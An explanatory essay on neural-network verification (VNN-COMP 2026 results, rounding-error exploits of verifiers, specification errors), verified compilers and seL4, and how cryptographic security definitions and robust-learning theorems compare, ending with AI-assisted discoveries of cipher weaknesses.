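VNN-COMP is a yearly competition between programs that verify neural networks. In 2026 the organisers ran 13 programs on 3,373 problems in the main track, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved about 94% of them. α,β-CROWN first calculates ranges for the units' values, much as Chen and colleagues did for PDFs, and splits the problem into cases only where the ranges are too wide. The table gives its results on six benchmarks.

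| Benchmark | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Image networks trained for provability | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| MalBeWare, malware classifiers | 150 | 121 | 29 | 0 |
| safeNLP, sentence classifiers | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |

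Three programs solved every ACAS Xu problem within the 116-second limit for each, including those on which Reluplex timed out in 2017. VGG-16 has 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. Exact methods could not handle networks of ordinary size in 2020, so this is a large advance.

However, a network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters, yet α,β-CROWN failed on 77 of 200 problems that allowed changes of one brightness step. The designers had removed the easy cases, which makes transformers look somewhat harder to verify than they are. The language models behind chatbots also use transformers, but are far larger than any network in the competition.

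The malware problems were easy by comparison. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic baseline, solved 149 of the 150 malware problems but only 92 of the 186 ACAS Xu problems. But Ladner and colleagues had no description of the malware properties to publish, so the high score doesn't show which attacks the proofs rule out.

Verifiers also make mistakes. The judges rejected 94 answers from the program in fourth place and one from the winner. The rejected answers could be false proofs or counterexamples that failed the judges' check. A false proof is normally caught only if another program finds a counterexample. On the vision transformers, a program called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. The results don't show whether ACT was right, because the benchmark's designers had removed most of the problems with known counterexamples.

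### Rounding errors

Most verifiers analyze networks as if arithmetic were exact, but computers round. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, while subtracting 100 million from itself and then adding 1 gives 1. A network performs millions of such operations, and its result can depend slightly on their order.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding errors to contradict a verifier's proofs. They took pictures that the verifier had certified and changed the brightness until the verifier only just certified them. The allowed set then contained an altered picture that the network barely classified correctly, and tiny random changes could make the network misclassify it. They found misclassified pictures within the certified sets for networks trained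 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Each way of running a network, on an ordinary processor or a graphics chip, rounds differently, so each needed its own pictures.

Their starting pictures were artificial, since they had adjusted the brightness to the edge of what the verifier would accept. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports the same kind of failure within the certified radius of unaltered test pictures.

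An attacker who supplies the network has a bigger advantage. Jia and Rinard also built networks whose rounding errors made CROWN, the verifier on which α,β-CROWN is based, give wrong results. This could fool a company that uses such a verifier to decide whether to accept someone else's network. To prevent this, the proof can include a cautious bound on rounding errors, or the network can calculate with whole numbers. Katz and colleagues monitored the accumulated error in Reluplex, but acknowledged that this did not guarantee correct results.

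The competition's organisers changed their rules for the same reason. They had previously accepted counterexamples that slightly exceeded the stated limits, so one program could prove a property and another refute it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 they required the altered input to meet the limits exactly. If the network's output missed the required value by no more than 0.0001, the program still got its points, but its answer didn't count against another program's proof.

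### Proving the wrong thing

A specification can be wrong even when the proof and the arithmetic are right. One ACAS Xu property required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex found violations in 35 of 36 networks. The researchers later learned that this behaviour was acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the other aircraft is far away.

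That mistake came to light because the proof failed, but a specification that is too weak is harder to notice because the proof succeeds. The property about an aircraft straight ahead forbids only the advice "clear of conflict", so a network that always advised turning the wrong way would satisfy it. At the speeds it specifies, the aircraft would also meet in less than a second, so good advice would come too late to help much. Katz and colleagues checked other properties too, but they did not prove that following the networks' advice avoids collisions, which they left for future work.

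### Compilers and an operating system

Ordinary software better shows what a proof can achieve when the specification is good. A compiler translates a program into processor instructions, and its specification is that the translation must behave as the original program does. *Finding and understanding bugs in C compilers* (2011) introduced Csmith, which generates random test programs to find compiler errors. In three years its developers reported more than 325 new bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

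CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of its central parts. Testing with Csmith found errors that made CompCert produce wrong code, but only in parts the proof didn't cover. The blog post *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019) quotes the researchers' conclusion that about six years of processor time had revealed no wrong translations in a version from early 2011. That version also had none of the middle-stage errors that the other compilers all had. This is unusually strong evidence for a proof, because the researchers were trying to find errors and did find them in every other compiler they tested.

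Testing improved the unverified compilers as well. In a later run of a million random programs, CompCert made no errors and GCC, a widely used compiler, made one. Another million programs revealed no errors in CompCert, GCC, or a third compiler, Clang.

seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls access to memory and hardware. Its developers have proved that its code meets its specification. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the proof's assumptions, including that the hardware works as specified and that handwritten assembly code manages the processor's memory caches correctly. The proof also leaves out about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel. It originally assumed that the compiler was correct too, but the developers have since used an automatic tool to check the compiled code, at least for moderate levels of optimisation.

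An engineer can use a list like this to decide where to look for the remaining faults. An attacker targeting seL4 would have to find a fault in a small amount of carefully reviewed code or in the hardware.

### If AI makes proofs cheap

AI has already reduced the work needed to build a verifier. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months using Claude Code, an AI programming agent. It came second in the 2026 competition, with 2,279 points to the winner's 2,344, and the judges rejected none of its answers. Nnenum, an older verifier from the same university, came eleventh.

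If AI also makes proofs easy to produce, writing the specification could become the main difficulty. This is plausible for ordinary software. The developers of seL4 say they left some parts unproved because they had limited resources, and that other groups have verified similar code. Easier proofs could therefore reduce the number of assumptions. They would not reveal an error in the specification, and even verifying a compiler requires exact descriptions of the programming language and the processor, which are complicated and easy to get wrong.

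Another difficulty with neural networks is that the desired property is often false. For the CIFAR-10 network with 35.49% certified accuracy, the verifier ran out of time on just 1.34% of the test images, so a perfect verifier could raise certified accuracy to 36.83% at most. The network classified about another 20% of the test images correctly, but each had a nearby counterexample. A programmer can usually fix an error in ordinary software by correcting the faulty line, but fixing one in a neural network requires retraining, which may create new errors elsewhere.

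Proofs that take little effort to produce also need to be easy to check. If a program outputs a complete proof, a small, trusted checker can confirm it, regardless of who or what wrote the program. The competition doesn't yet require such a proof when a program reports that a property holds, although Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal. For now, trusting Vibecheck's reports that a property holds means trusting the code that the AI wrote.

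A new version of the competition's specification language can describe properties that compare two networks, or two runs of the same network, which the old version could not. But an engineer still has to know which properties to require. For malware, this means listing every edit an attacker could make without breaking the program.

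## Cryptography: why its guarantees hold for any message, and when they do not

In the standard specification for encryption, the attacker chooses the messages, so the specification doesn't need to list the ones people might send. The same encryption method can therefore protect photographs, medical records and phone calls without a separate proof for each.

### A game with two messages

Cryptographers usually assume that the attacker knows everything about the method except the key, a secret random number that is often 128 bits long. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) traces this threat model to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should cause no trouble if the enemy steals it.

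In the chosen-plaintext game, a referee picks a random key. The attacker can send the referee any messages and get them back encrypted. The attacker then submits two messages of equal length, and the referee tosses a fair coin, encrypts one of them and returns the result. After asking for as many further encryptions as they like, the attacker guesses which message it was. Their advantage is

|Pr[the guess is right] − 1/2|

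The encryption is secure if no attacker with a feasible amount of computing power has more than a negligible advantage. This is equivalent to semantic security, which Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali developed in the 1980s. Evans (2019) summarises it in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* as the requirement that an attacker gains no advantage from intercepting an encrypted message.

The attacker could submit "attack at dawn" and "defend at noon", or two copies of a patient's file that differ in one digit. If the method leaked something about even one pair an attacker could find, the attacker would submit that pair and win. Security in the game therefore covers every such pair, and the proof needs no assumption about which messages people usually send.

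An attacker can easily defeat a method that always encrypts the same message in the same way. The attacker asks for an encryption of the first message and compares it with the referee's answer to learn which message the referee encrypted. Secure methods prevent this by using a new value for each encryption, such as a random number.

### From a hard problem to a secure message

The one-time pad shows how encryption can hide every message equally well. The sender takes a random key as long as the message and flips each message bit where the matching key bit is 1. The message 0110 with the key 1010 becomes 1100, and so does the message 1111 with the key 0011. Each of the 16 possible four-bit messages has exactly one key that turns it into 1100. All the keys are equally likely, so someone who sees 1100 learns nothing about the message.

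The one-time pad needs a new key as long as each message, which is impractical for a film or a phone call. Practical methods can stretch a short key into a long string that looks random. The string isn't random, so the proof now holds only if no feasible program can tell such strings from random ones.

A reduction connects this assumption to the game. Suppose a program wins 60% of the time when the referee encrypts with a stretched key. We can test whether an unknown string is random by using it as the pad in the game and checking whether the program guesses correctly. If the string is truly random, the method is a one-time pad, so the program is right exactly 50% of the time. If the string is stretched, the program is right 60% of the time. Anyone who could break the encryption could therefore also tell stretched strings from random ones, so if telling them apart is infeasible, breaking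 the encryption is too.

The reduction doesn't prove that telling the strings apart is hard. Confidence in that comes from years of failed attempts, much like confidence in an image classifier that has withstood every attack so far. But a few follow-up papers undermined many early image defences, whereas the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), adopted in 2001, has held up despite being one of the most heavily studied ciphers. AES-128 uses ten rounds of the same scrambling step, and researchers also attack weakened versions with fewer rounds. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the model Claude Mythos Preview made the best attack on seven rounds 200 to 800 times faster. The earlier work that attack builds on assumes that the attacker can get 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages encrypted, about 4 × 10³¹, so even the seven-round version remains safe in practice.

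A large safety margin can still shrink quickly. The best earlier attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of the cipher LEA needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages. Anthropic reports an attack that needs fewer than 2³⁰ messages and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer, though it doesn't work on the full cipher.

### Using a proof inside a larger system

A method that is secure on its own may fail inside a larger system, for example if an attacker can copy a message from one conversation into another. *Universally Composable Security* (Canetti, 2001) defines security in a way that accounts for this. The definition compares a real protocol with an imaginary one in which a perfectly trustworthy party carries out the task. For private messaging, that party would take Alice's message, hand it to Bob and tell the attacker only how long it was.

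An outside program, called the environment, represents everything else that might be running. It chooses everyone's inputs, receives their outputs and can communicate with the attacker at any time. The real protocol is secure if, for every attack on it, there is an attack on the imaginary one that no feasible environment can distinguish from it. Canetti proved that engineers can then design a larger system as if they had the trustworthy party, and the system will stay secure when the real protocol replaces that party.

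Some tasks, such as committing to a secret choice and revealing it later, can't meet this standard unless the participants start with something they all trust, such as a shared random string. Differential privacy guarantees also hold when private computations are combined, although the ε values add up. Defences for machine learning often fail when combined, as Peters-Gill and colleagues showed with agents that were protected individually but not together.

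### Evans's comparison

David Evans, a computer scientist who helped create the EvadeML attack on PDF detectors, compared three fields on a slide in his 2017 talk *Shrinking and Exploring Adversarial Search Spaces*. The table gives the slide's entries.

| Field | Chance that a random guess succeeds | What threat models describe | Proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 2⁻¹²⁸ | Attackers with unlimited or limited resources | Required |
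| System security | 2⁻³² | Capabilities, motivations, rationality | Common |
| Adversarial machine learning | 2⁻¹¹ and 2⁻⁶ | White-box and black-box access | Rare |

The first figure is the chance of guessing a 128-bit key at the first attempt. An attacker making a billion guesses a second for a year would have about one chance in 10²² of finding the key. If each attempt had a 2⁻⁶ chance of success, an attacker would need 64 attempts on average, and at 2⁻¹¹ about 2,000. The slide doesn't explain how Evans arrived at the two figures for machine learning, so they are best treated as rough orders of magnitude.

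They may even make machine learning look more secure than it is, because attackers rarely have to guess at random. In the same talk, Evans reported that inserting one particular piece of a harmless document worked for 162 of 500 malicious PDFs.

His keynote the following year, *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?* (Evans, 2018), criticised the definitions behind such numbers. If an adversarial example is any input close to another that gets a different answer, every model that gives more than one answer has some. Limiting the attacker to small changes is also unnatural, and the definition treats all successful attacks as equally valuable. For malware, Evans preferred to require only that the altered file behaves like the original and that the detector classifies it as harmless, however much the files differ.

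Evans argued that defences should start from a clear definition of what the attacker wants and can do, instead of trying to stop particular attacks. The chosen-plaintext game is one such definition. In his 2019 lecture, Evans asked whether machine learning could have equally precise threat models and proofs. He also quoted Nicholas Carlini's description of the field as "pre-Shannon", a reference to Claude Shannon, who gave cryptography a mathematical basis in the 1940s.

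### Two definitions of a robust error

The closest equivalent of "any message" in learning theory is "any distribution". A learner gets examples drawn at random from an unknown distribution, and a distribution-free guarantee has to hold whatever that distribution is. Whether robust learning can have such a guarantee depends on what counts as an error.

Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, compare two definitions for inputs that are lists of n bits. Here c is the correct rule, h is the rule the learner produces, and B(x) contains every list that differs from x in at most ρ bits. The "exact in the ball" error is

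R_E(h, c) = Pr over x [ some z in B(x) has h(z) ≠ c(z) ]

and the "constant in the ball" error is

R_C(h, c) = Pr over x [ some z in B(x) has h(z) ≠ c(x) ]

The two definitions differ only in the last letter. The first compares the learner's answer with the correct answer for the altered input, while the second compares it with the correct answer for the original. The table shows both definitions applied to a malicious program that an attacker has altered.

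| Altered program is really | Detector's answer | Error under "exact" | Error under "constant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | No | No |
| Malicious | Harmless | Yes | Yes |
| Harmless | Harmless | No | Yes |
| Harmless | Malicious | Yes | No |

The definitions disagree only when the alteration changes the input's true label. Experiments with norm-bounded attacks on images use the "constant" definition, which assumes that a small enough change never does this. Changes to programs and PDFs easily can. When Tong and colleagues' feature-space attack deleted the script that made a PDF dangerous, they still labelled the altered file as malicious for retraining.

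Gourdeau and colleagues prefer the "exact" definition because the correct rule never makes an error under it, whereas it can be wrong on every input under the "constant" definition. For example, if the task is to tell whether a list of bits contains an odd number of ones, changing any bit changes the correct answer, so the correct rule has an error of 100% under the "constant" definition. The "exact" definition is hard to use in practice because measuring the error requires the correct answer for every altered input. Evans points out that anyone who could get those answers wouldn't need a learned classifier.

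### An impossibility theorem for one changed bit

Under the "exact" definition, Gourdeau and colleagues prove that almost nothing is robustly learnable for every distribution, even if the attacker can change only one bit and the learner has unlimited computing power. The learner knows in advance that the correct rule belongs to some set of candidates. It can learn robustly from a number of examples that grows only polynomially with n only if that set is trivial, meaning that it contains one rule, or two that disagree on every input. With two such rules, a single example shows which is correct.

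Suppose every app in the training data either reads the contact list and uses the camera, or does neither. The correct rule is either "flag apps that read contacts" or "flag apps that use the camera". The rules agree on every app in the data, so a learner can choose either and make no mistakes on ordinary apps. But an attacker who changes one of these features produces an app on which the rules disagree. Any answer the learner gives for that app is wrong under one of the rules, so its robust errors under the two rules add up to at least 100%. If each rule is equally likely to be correct, the learner's expected robust error is at least 50%.

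More data from the same source wouldn't help, because no app from that source has just one of the features. The general proof uses a distribution in which every input can occur, but the inputs that would distinguish the rules are so rare that a sample of reasonable size probably contains none.

The theorem doesn't rule out robust learning for particular distributions. Gourdeau and colleagues study rules that flag an input only if certain features are all present. If similar inputs have similar probabilities, these rules are robustly learnable as long as the number of bits the attacker can change grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length n. If it grows faster, learning them robustly takes too many examples, even when each input bit is set by a fair coin toss.

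For example, suppose the correct rule flags a list only if it has all 40 features in a particular set, and the learner must work out which of two non-overlapping sets that is. The chance that a random list has all 40 features of a given set is one in 2⁴⁰, so a million random training lists almost certainly include none that either candidate rule would flag, and the learner can't tell which rule is correct. At least half of random lists have 20 or more features from the first set, so an attacker who can change 20 features can complete that set. The two rules then disagree about the altered list, and the learner has to guess which to follow.

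The problem disappears if the learner can choose inputs and get the correct answers for them. It can start with every feature present and remove one at a time to see which removals change the answer. The learner needs this ability to choose inputs to get any guarantee, whereas cryptographic proofs allow it to the attacker to make the guarantee stronger.

### A positive theorem under the other definition

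Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, reach a much more encouraging result. They define robust error as

R_U(h) = E over (x, y) [ max over z in U(x) of 1[h(z) ≠ y] ]

where y is the label of the original input and U(x) is the set of alterations available to the attacker. The term 1[h(z) ≠ y] is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. This is the "constant" definition, except that U(x) can be any set of alterations, including appending a megabyte to a file.

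Their theorem covers every set of candidate rules with a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible combination. Rules of the form "flag files larger than some size" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule can flag the smaller of two files without also flagging the larger. For any distribution and any choice of U, a learner with enough examples can come as close as required to the robust error of the best candidate rule. In the worst case, the bound on the number of examples grows exponentially with the VC dimension.

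The learner may have to combine several candidate rules instead of choosing one. Montasser and colleagues construct a set of rules with a VC dimension of at most 1. For any number of training examples, there is a distribution on which some rule in the set is perfectly robust, but a method that picks a single rule from the set has at least a one-in-seven chance of a robust error above 12.5%. In the basic version of the construction, each rule makes mistakes near some inputs, but no two rules make mistakes in the same place. A majority vote of three rules therefore makes no mistakes.

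Adversarial training normally picks a single network from a fixed design, so this theorem means it isn't guaranteed to succeed, even with unlimited data. But the rules in the construction are artificial, and the theorem doesn't show that adversarial training fails this way in practice.

The two main results are compatible. Gourdeau's later *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) restates the impossibility theorem and contrasts it with a 2019 guarantee for the "constant" definition. In the app example, an attacker who changes one feature can always make either rule disagree with the original label, so even the best candidate has a robust error of 100%. Montasser and colleagues' theorem still applies, but it guarantees only a robust error close to the best candidate's.

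### Whether learning can be as general as encryption

Montasser and colleagues' theorem holds for any distribution, which is a much weaker guarantee than one that holds for any message. It requires inputs to come from the same distribution as the training data, and the attacker to alter them only in ways that the perturbation set U allows. Malware doesn't fit the first requirement, because it changes from month to month and its writers choose which programs to modify. An attacker who can submit any input needs only one that the classifier gets wrong, even if the average error is tiny. A guarantee comparable to encryption's would require a classifier with no mistakes that an attacker could feasibly find.

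The difference seems to arise mainly because the designer of an encryption method also decides what a correct answer is. Decryption has to return the original bits, whether they represent a love letter or a tax return. A classifier's correct answers depend on what the input means, and its designer knows the correct rule only through examples.

The designer of an encryption method can also give the defender a secret that is easy to change and very hard to guess. Each extra bit in a well-designed key doubles the number of keys an attacker would have to try. Evans's group tried to give a defender of image classifiers a similar advantage. Their detector compared a model's outputs on an image with its outputs on simplified versions of that image, and they then randomized the threshold for raising an alarm. According to Evans's 2019 lecture, this increased the average l_2 change needed to fool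 the detector on MNIST from 2.80 to 3.63, about 30%, which is a far smaller gain than a longer key provides.

Cryptography can make robust learning harder. In a construction by Gourdeau and colleagues, each input contains a difficult problem and, in its last bit, the answer. An ordinary learner can read the last bit, but an attacker can change it, so a robust learner has to solve the problem. If the problem comes from cryptography, this may be infeasible even though a robust classifier exists. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019) proves a partial converse, that some tasks for which robust learning is infeasible could be used to build one-way functions. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and they are a basic ingredient of cryptography.

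### What encryption does not hide

The two messages in the chosen-plaintext game must have the same length. Otherwise, an attacker could submit one short message and one long one and usually tell from the ciphertext's length which one the referee had encrypted. The proof therefore doesn't rule out leaking a message's length, which sometimes reveals its content.

Internet phone software may compress speech by using more bytes for complicated sounds than for simple ones, and encryption usually leaves these differences in length visible. Wright, Ballard and colleagues (2008), in *Spot Me if You Can*, used the lengths of encrypted packets to recognise phrases in simulated calls. They identified phrases with an average accuracy of 50%, and some with more than 90%, even though the encryption met its specification. Making every packet the same length would stop this leak, but would lose much of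 the saving from compression.

Engineers create a more serious problem when they weaken encryption so that a database can search or sort data without decrypting it. Deterministic encryption always turns the same value into the same code, so the database can find all the patients with a given diagnosis. Order-preserving encryption gives larger values larger codes, so the database can sort patients by age. An attacker can win the chosen-plaintext game against either scheme by comparing or sorting the codes.

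In *Inference Attacks on Property-Preserving Encrypted Databases*, Naveed, Kamara and Wright (2015) measured how much an attacker could recover from encrypted patient records, using data from 200 US hospitals. The attacker had the encrypted columns and public statistics about similar patients. If one code appears in 60% of the records and one value is equally common in the public data, they probably match. If the encryption preserves order and a column contains every severity level, sorting the codes reveals which level each one represents. For 95% of the hospitals, the attacks recovered values encrypted with order-preserving encryption, such as age and disease severity, for more than 80% of patients. For more than 60% of the hospitals, they recovered deterministically encrypted values, such as sex, race and risk of death, for more than 60% of patients.

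The designers of CryptDB, a database system that uses these methods, replied that the study had ignored their instructions, which advised administrators to mark sensitive columns for stronger encryption and to use order-preserving encryption only for values that are hard to predict. Their reply is fair, but it means that security depends on the data. Deterministic encryption may be safe for a column of random serial numbers, but it is not safe for a column with two possible values. An engineer who applies the method to a different kind of data therefore has to check its security again, much as with a defence for a classifier.

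### When an assumption fails

If a cryptographic assumption is false, every system that relies on it is affected, whatever kind of data the system protects. The damage is wider when more methods share the assumption.

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, used to prove who sent a message, and is designed to resist quantum computers. Its designers included researchers at Leiden University and the Dutch research centre CWI, according to the university's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. In 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher at Anthropic, found a much better attack in about 60 hours.

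HAWK's security depends on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that efficiently finding a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice would allow an attack, but they didn't know whether this was possible. The model found such a symmetry, and Anthropic reports that this reduced the expected work of recovering a key for HAWK-256, the smallest version, from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. If each unit of work took a billionth of a second, the time would fall from 585 years to less than five minutes. Larger keys remain impractical to attack, but they would have to be twice as long to give the security originally intended.

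The damage was limited because nobody had deployed HAWK and the symmetry is specific to its lattice. A weakness shared by several standards would be much worse. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a November review by outside cryptographers, covers a separate Anthropic finding about module lattices, a family that underlies several US standards for resisting quantum computers. The new attack needs a large quantum computer and, against the current standards, vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, so it doesn't threaten them today. But it implies that larger keys would add less security than cryptographers had believed.

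On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. They told the US government, but did not publicly name the algorithms or describe their methods. They described the weaknesses as mathematical, so fixing a bug in one product wouldn't remove them. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public, did not affect the US post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice findings. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

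A failure of this kind can also expose messages sent in the past. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a warning from the US National Security Agency that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. Changing the algorithm protects new messages but not copies that someone has already stored. By contrast, a new attack on a malware detector doesn't undo the detector's earlier detections.

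Failures in machine learning usually spread less widely than failures in cryptography. An attack that gets malicious PDFs past a detector does nothing to a speech recognizer, and may not even work on another PDF detector. The main exception is when several systems are built on the same model, such as a public speech recognizer that other people have fine-tuned.

To prepare for such failures, CIRG recommends hybrids, which combine two methods based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both. It also recommends systems in which engineers can quickly replace either method. A hybrid needs more computation and longer messages, but it still decrypts every message correctly, whereas combining two malware detectors adds false alarms.
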